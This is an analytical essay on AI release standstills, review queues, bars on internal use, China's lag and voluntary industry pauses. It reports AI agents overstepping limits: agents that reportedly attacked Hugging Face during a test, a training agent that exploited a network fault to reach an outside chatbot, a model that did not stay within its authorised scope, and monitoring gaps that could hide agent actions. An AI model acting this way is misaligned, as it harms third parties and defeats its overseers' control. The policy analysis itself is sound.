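A common release date, like the one for China's first group of chatbot approvals, leaves little reward for being a few days faster. In the example, though, grouping makes Alder and Birch wait as long as the last developer in a queue, and it benefits nobody. Grouping is attractive only if reviewing the models together saves time. If shared equipment and questions cut each review from 30 days to 20, the whole group would finish on day 90, which is the average finish date under the other orders.

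Grid operators save time by grouping projects because one study can cover every project in an area. Examiners would still have to test each AI model separately, so grouping would probably save less time. The reason for grouping applicants in *Ashbacker* doesn't apply here, because an AI authority can approve both Alder and Birch without comparing them.

The group's members could also share a place in the queue but each release their model as soon as it passes, rather than on a common date. First-day generic applicants do much the same. This keeps the benefit of ties without making a developer whose model passes quickly wait for one whose model has problems.

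#### Risk

Examiners who order applications by risk could start with either the most dangerous model or the safest. If they start with the most dangerous, a developer may exaggerate its model's abilities to be examined sooner, and the most dangerous model may also be the first to reach the public. If they start with the safest, developers have a reason to understate the danger.

The second version has one advantage, which is that approvals come earlier on average when safer models need shorter reviews. Suppose Alder's review takes 10 days and the others take 30 each. If the authority examines Alder first, approvals come on days 40, 70 and 100, for an average of day 70. If it examines Alder last, they come on days 60, 90 and 100, for an average of about day 83. An authority could get much of this benefit by keeping a separate short queue for models that resemble ones it has already passed,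 as long as its own quick test confirmed the resemblance.

Drug regulators usually speed up reviews to help patients who have no treatment. That reason is weak for a model that does roughly what three models on sale already do. It is stronger for a model that can repair hospital software, but the developer could give hospitals supervised access without moving the public release forward. The FDA's record on early entrants doesn't make clear whether the first model of a new kind would get through review faster or slower. Public demand might speed up the review, but examiners might need longer because they have never seen such a model before, as happens with medical devices.

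The case for reviewing the most dangerous models first is much stronger when the models are already in use. Delaying a review then no longer prevents a model from being used, so the review protects the public only once it is finished.

#### Payment

Selling places in the queue shows how much each developer would pay to avoid a week's delay, but it favours whoever gains most from speed, usually the developer with the most customers or investors. A start-up would nearly always come last. The voucher system helps small companies a little because they can earn a voucher and sell it to a large one. A legislature could similarly grant an earlier review, to use or sell, to a developer that did something costly and useful, such as repairing the software of small hospitals for free.

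Radio auctions don't justify selling places in a queue for AI review. The FCC can't create more frequencies, so an auction at least earns the public some money for a limited resource. But the queue for AI review forms because the authority has too few examiners, and if it sold the first place, it would earn more the slower it worked. Fixed fees are safer if the authority has to spend them on staff. When Congress let the FDA charge such fees in 1992, reviews became considerably faster, and companies didn't have to outbid each other.

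## What continues while a release is barred

If the law bars only release, a developer waiting for an examiner can still use the finished model internally, build the next one with its help and sign up customers for launch day. A bar on release can therefore change which developer sells a model first without changing which developer finishes the next model first.

### Work on the next model

Suppose Alder finishes a model on day 0 and Birch finishes a similar one on day 21. Each then starts on a successor that would take 120 days with its older tools. The new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, which cuts the work to 80 days. An authority makes Alder wait 90 days to release its model but does not restrict Birch.

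| Rule for Alder | Alder may release its first model | Alder finishes its successor | Birch finishes its successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | day 0 | day 80 | day 101 |
| Bar on release | day 90 | day 80 | day 101 |
| Bar on release and internal use | day 90 | day 110 | day 101 |

If only release is barred, Birch reaches customers 69 days before Alder, but Alder still finishes its successor model 21 days before Birch finishes its own. Alder would have that successor ten days before it could sell the first model, and might skip selling the first.

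If the bar covers internal use too, Alder works at the old speed for 90 days, then does the last 30 days' worth of work in 20 with the new model. Its successor arrives 30 days later than it would without the bar. In general, a bar of T days delays the successor by T × (1 − 1/k), where k is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. Alder's lead is 21 days, so a 90-day bar puts its successor behind Birch's only if k is above about 1.3. If k were 1.1, the bar would delay Alder's successor by about eight days.

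The example leaves out that sales pay for computers, so a long bar on release would eventually slow Alder's research as well. In the short run, the bar might even speed up that research, because Alder could use the computers it had set aside for customers. Birch also couldn't train its own models on the unreleased model's answers.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most of the public evidence on k comes from Anthropic. The company said in September that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic put the February share at under 1 percent. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

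The share of work done by AI doesn't measure how much AI speeds the work up. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

Later figures from Anthropic's amended share prospectus look more dramatic. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic added in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July to September, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Since April, that value has exceeded the monthly cost of staff, excluding their shares.

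These numbers are compatible with the missing doubling. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process has a limited effect on the whole. If writing code takes half the time a project needs, doing it 45 times faster makes the whole project only 1.96 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller, because the amount of useful code increases by less than a factor of 45.

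The 250-fold growth shows how heavily Anthropic uses Claude, but not what the company gained. A prospectus is also meant to attract investors, and this one presents internal use as compounding, with each version of Claude helping to build the next.

Tests of research skill have a related limit. One benchmark gives an AI system the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the benchmark 15 months later. But the essay acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

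For a standstill, k is the gain from one new model over the model before it. None of these figures measures that gain, but the September finding suggests an upper limit. If all of Anthropic's AI tools together had not yet doubled its pace, one new model probably made research less than twice as fast. A 90-day bar on internal use would then delay the successor by less than 45 days, just short of a typical leader's seven-week lead. This limit could rise quickly if the tools improve as fast as Anthropic expects.

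### Bringing internal use under review

California and New York require only periodic summaries of the risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce stop internal use in an emergency. Amodei's outline goes further and includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a model to help build the next one.

One objection to any such wait is that a developer has to use a model to test it. Its staff must run the model for weeks to find out whether it deceives them, breaks into computers or ignores its limits. They also need AI to do the testing. Anthropic, for example, increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, according to Business Standard. A complete ban on internal use would leave the authority with less evidence when the wait ended.

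The objection rules out a complete ban, but a law can allow the model to be used for certain purposes. It could let named staff run the model on isolated computers for testing and security work, and require logs that an inspector can read. It could also limit how much computation the model uses. If thorough testing takes 2 percent of a developer's computers and the new model is running on 20 percent, the developer is probably using it for something else.

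Some work would still be hard to classify. To find out whether a model can do AI research, testers have to let it do some. If it discovers a better training method during the test, the developer has both a test result and an improvement for its next model. The law could forbid testers from sharing the method until the review ends, but the researchers best able to judge the test may also be building the next model.

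Allowing tests also leaves some of the danger in place. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test. Limiting internal use would mainly slow progress from one model to the next. To prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack, an authority would also have to set rules for the testing environment.

### How far behind the outsiders are

A national standstill may not bind foreign developers, and the reported American framework exempts open-weight models. How much this matters depends on how soon foreign or open-weight developers can match a model whose release is barred.

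The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap on its capability index was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag seems longer on cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts it at four to seven months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

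These estimates also give a rough idea of how far behind China is, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese developers may have better models that they haven't released, just as American ones do.

The table takes a month as 30 days and supposes that a review delays only the closed model.

| Lag of the outsiders | Left after a 30-day review | Left after a 90-day review |
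|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 90 days | 30 days |
| 6 months | 150 days | 90 days |
| 7 months | 180 days | 120 days |

The leader stays ahead in every case, and the true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month gap nearly eight months. Part of the difference may come from testers running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can lower the models' scores.

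A lag of four months also doesn't mean that an open-weight model will match today's best closed model four months from now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached a new open model's level. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of model ability, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60, and Z.ai might well have needed longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

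Ordinary users notice less of a difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. In March the best Anthropic model had 1,503 points and the best Alibaba model had 1,449. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58 percent of the time. The Chinese models may already be good enough for customers with simple tasks, and Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that companies have increasingly turned to them for some tasks because they are cheap. American developers would lose few of those customers because of a standstill on frontier models, since those customers weren't waiting for one.

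The lag also limits how long a standstill can be useful. If open-weight models reach the same cyber abilities after six months, withholding a closed model in month seven no longer keeps those abilities from attackers. Meanwhile, defenders would still be unable to use the closed model, even though anyone could download an equivalent.

### Would a domestic standstill hand the lead to China?

The numbers mostly don't support this argument for a single review. Even a 90-day wait leaves the best American model about a month ahead, and the review adds less than 90 days of delay if the developer would have held the model back anyway for its own tests.

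A company can lose its lead without the country losing its own, though the two are often conflated. If the authority stops one American developer for 90 days, a domestic rival seven weeks behind takes the lead on day 49, about 71 days before the open-weight models catch up. Even a slow queue has a limited effect on the national lead, because the first developer to clear a 30-day review can release on day 30 and keep the country 90 days ahead.

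Security officials may also care more about whether the government can use a model than whether customers can buy it. A bar on public release need not stop the American government from using the model for defence during a review.

The argument is much stronger when delays affect development, because those delays add up. A 90-day bar on every release brings each American model out 90 days late, but still 30 days ahead of its Chinese counterpart. If a bar on internal use also delays each successor by 30 days, as in Alder's case, a four-month lead is gone after four generations of models. If every training run had to wait 90 days for a permit and developers could do no useful work while waiting, the lead would disappear during the second generation.

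These sums assume that Chinese developers keep their present speed, but they may run short of chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The limits are too new to show up in the lag. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, defending the administration's policy, said China's own chip industry is probably many years behind.

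#### Rules on market access

A country can apply a standstill to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based. If the United States required a 90-day review of all models, an American model finished on day 0 could go on sale on day 90, and a Chinese model finished on day 120 could go on sale on day 210. The American developer would keep its four-month lead in the US market.

The American developer would lose some of that lead in other countries. In Brazil or Indonesia, the Chinese developer could start selling on day 120, 30 days after the American model came out. The United States could let its developers sell abroad during the review, but foreign customers would then have a model that American officials had not yet cleared, and people in the United States could probably access it too.

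Market rules are also hard to apply to open-weight models. A law could stop cloud companies from hosting an unreviewed model and large businesses from building products on it. That would protect American developers' sales, but it would do little to stop criminals from downloading the model and running it themselves.

### The US–China dialogue

A standstill that both countries adopted would avoid most of these problems. The two countries have started to talk about AI, but not yet about a standstill. Their first dialogue took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue it. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"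 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. But the investor Stephen Wu points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who is responsible for it on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own major developers report serious incidents. Congress hasn't passed a law requiring this.

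The subject closest to a standstill came up in November, when Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, he instead announced an understanding that a human must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

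Nothing reported from these meetings would make a developer in either country wait. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. Anthropic, by contrast, called in June for a global way, verifiable by each side, to slow or pause frontier development.

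A delay in releasing new models would be much easier to verify than a delay in using them to build their successors. If both countries agreed to hold back new models for 90 days after filing, each could see when the other's companies released them, and the gap between the countries would stay at four months. To check that nobody was using the unreleased models to build new ones, each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centers.

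## Pauses that developers impose on themselves

Developers can also pause without a law or treaty requiring it, and some have promised to do so in certain circumstances. A company that pauses alone may fall behind its rivals, so several of these promises depend on what those rivals do.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger for this switch would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

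The promise in OpenAI's Charter works as a priority rule because the project in front goes first and OpenAI gives up its own attempt. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and a company that considers its competitors careless will never find one that qualifies. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement, leaves out the promise. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it continues, but he doesn't say what would trigger them or which project would go first.

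OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own rules for models that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches the highest danger level, Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Another clause in the framework lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival builds or releases a model with dangerous abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

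Weaker safeguards can shorten the wait. Suppose OpenAI needs 60 days to build its full safeguards, but only 25 to build safeguards slightly better than a careless rival's. Once the rival releases its model, the clause could shorten OpenAI's wait by 35 days. The condition about overall risk should limit this, but OpenAI could argue that another dangerous model adds little risk when a worse one is already on sale.

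Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise a pause in development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Under the version in force since 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

A company that leads by seven weeks can pause for six and still finish first, so Anthropic's condition makes commercial sense. But in a close race nobody has a significant lead, so if every developer adopted the condition, they would all be free to continue just when the formal models of racing predict the least caution. The policy still allows Anthropic to pause without such a lead, and in November the company postponed its next training run by at least six weeks.

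OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in late September the company was still "working on a framework to codify" its newer training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the clause about rivals.

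### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI slowed its work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August it also said that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its next model, Astra. Much of the work it stopped was reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
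|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on OpenAI's list of held-back models on 18 November |

The August measures were a partial halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller training runs continued and some work on Astra went ahead under stricter security, while many other jobs stayed paused. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is all it must do under the framework before development resumes. However, it had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became this dangerous,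 and in mid-August it hadn't finished the update.

OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Selected customers began getting the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

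The September pause began with a smaller accident on the 20th, when an agent in training exploited a fault in OpenAI's network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, added two independent barriers to the internet, and had teams of agents try to break out.

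The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it ended that pause on 1 October. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the repairs were sufficient. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

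#### What rivals released meanwhile

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before it ended. These launches don't show that pausing set OpenAI back, because both models must have been nearly finished before 20 September. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra throughout the pause.

A pause in training delays models that a company would have finished weeks or months later. A training run affected by both the two-week pause and the September one would have lost about 25 days, roughly half of a typical seven-week lead. The new monitoring could cause a longer total delay over time because it could slow every run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Reinforcement learning consists largely of such use, so a run that used to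 take 100 days could take up to 20 days longer on the same computers.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September shows that a leading developer can stop its most advanced training and restart it within two weeks. OpenAI also didn't cut the pause short when Anthropic released a strong model. But 11 days is too short to put most leads at risk, and after the accident OpenAI had technical and reputational reasons to stop, whatever its rivals were doing. Nobody can observe what would have happened if it had carried on. A better test of its willingness to lose ground is its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Holding that model back costs OpenAI sales while competitors' newest models are available.

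### Proposals to slow down together

Employees of AI companies have called for a joint slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The best-known proposal from an executive is Amodei's essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which has three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's to its systems, training and safety practices.
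- The leading companies would coordinate how fast they advance.
- Governments would cooperate to extend the slower pace worldwide.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each endorsed some version of the plan within hours.

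*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that Amodei proposed pacing development, not halting it. Companies would take enough time to test and safeguard their best models before releasing them or using them to train successors. The steps as reported include no fixed waiting period or rule on who may go first. Amodei became more specific only in November, when he mentioned a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before internal use.

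Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is fair for faults that hurt the buyer, but much weaker for accidents like the July attack, which hurt a company that had no part in the test.

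The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, contains neither a standstill nor a priority rule. No court can enforce its provisions on controls and audits. An auditor might discover only after a model's launch that the company had broken its own release rules.

Private talks may produce something closer to a standstill. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks and were reportedly working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. If the body's members agreed not to release a model before it passed a common test, each would have to wait for its result. The order of their releases would stay the same as long as the test took about equally long for everyone.

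### "We wait if you wait"

A conditional promise is meant to give each developer the assurance that a law would provide. Suppose Alder finishes a model on day 0 and Birch finishes a similar one on day 21. Each promises to hold its model for 60 days after finishing it, provided the other does the same. If both keep the promise, Alder releases on day 60 and Birch on day 81.

Alder has to know when Birch's wait really began. If Birch falsely claims that it finished its model on day −39, its 60 days end on day 21, just as the model becomes ready. It can then release 39 days before Alder without visibly breaking its word. An evaluator inside Birch could prevent this by recording a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's parameters, on the day the model is finished. Birch couldn't backdate the start of its wait, because the fingerprint can't be computed before the model exists.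 Safety repairs during the wait would change the fingerprint, so the evaluator would have to judge whether the repaired model was still essentially the same one.

Each developer also has to know whether the other is holding back. Private sales and internal use are much harder to see than a public launch, so the evaluators need access to usage records.

Even when the breach is a public launch, the leader sees it too late to stay ahead. If Birch breaks the promise by launching on day 21 and Alder responds the next day, Alder has lost first place and its whole lead. Requiring seven days' notice would fix most of this problem. If Birch gives notice on day 21, it can't release before day 28, and Alder can release on day 22. Alder's lead shrinks to six days, but Birch no longer gains first place by backing out.

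A promise to stop training can't depend on public announcements. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and relied on its announcements, could have paused about three weeks longer than it had promised.

Another problem is who pauses first. Two companies that each promise to pause if the other does can both keep their promises without ever pausing. They could solve this by agreeing on a starting date, or one could pause for a week and extend the pause only if the other joined.

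#### A third developer

Now suppose that a third developer, Cedar, has a similar model ready on day 40.

| Arrangement | Alder releases | Birch releases | Cedar releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | day 0 | day 21 | day 40 |
| Alder and Birch wait 60 days | day 60 | day 81 | day 40 |
| The same, but the promise lapses once Cedar releases | day 41 | day 41 | day 40 |
| Alder and Birch wait 18 days | day 18 | day 39 | day 40 |
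| All three wait 60 days | day 60 | day 81 | day 100 |

Cedar comes first if it stays out of the 60-day promise and last if it joins, so the others' restraint gives it a reason not to join. Letting the promise lapse when Cedar releases limits the damage but doesn't restore Alder's lead. If Alder and Birch foresee this, they may not promise to wait in the first place.

The members can still wait safely, but only for less time than the slowest member's lead over the fastest outsider, which is 19 days in this example. With real leads, the limit might be longer. Suppose every leading closed developer joined, the slowest was seven weeks behind the fastest, and the best open-weight models were four months behind the fastest. The slowest member would then lead the open-weight models by about 71 days, so it would still be ahead after a joint wait of 60 days but not after 90. If one leading closed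 developer stayed out, the safe wait could shrink to days or disappear.

### The competition-law risk

Rivals who agree to delay their products may break the law even if their reasons are good. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pacing agreement could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

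A company takes little antitrust risk by deciding alone to wait, but it takes more by publicly offering to wait if a rival does. In 2004 the American advertising company Valassis offered, on a call with investors, to leave its only rival's customers alone if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an unlawful invitation to collude, although the two companies had made no agreement, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer that offered to wait for safety reasons would have a better defence than Valassis, which wanted higher prices.

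Lawyers disagree about how good that defence would be. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had made their position hard to defend by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they should have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run. He would defend them under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits some restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs.

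Such cooperation can break competition law. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology also agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for that agreement. AI developers would face less legal risk if they agreed on a minimum standard that each remained free to exceed.

#### Exemptions and government roles

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).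 He fears they want protection from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, raised a similar objection. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit the antitrust damages that companies owe over joint research they have reported to the government, but the law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial. Companies can also request a business review, in which they describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. The head of the antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

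A favourable answer would not stop customers or state governments from suing. It would also have to go beyond a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyber threats. As Mondaq notes, that statement covers technical warnings and doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop AI or when they release it.

Lawyers usually advise competitors not to share their development and release plans, but a conditional promise to pause works only if each company can check the others' plans. An independent evaluator could help by collecting finishing dates and release notices in confidence and telling each company only whether the condition still held. This would reduce the exchange of sensitive information, but the companies would still be agreeing to delay their products.

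Congress could remove most of the risk by imposing the same wait on every developer, because companies that obey a statute don't need to agree with one another. A law could also bind Cedar, which a private promise can't. Short of that, Congress could exempt a specified joint wait that has a maximum length, an end date and membership open to any developer. Those limits would address part of Ferguson's objection, because newcomers could join on the same terms and the companies couldn't keep extending the delay themselves.
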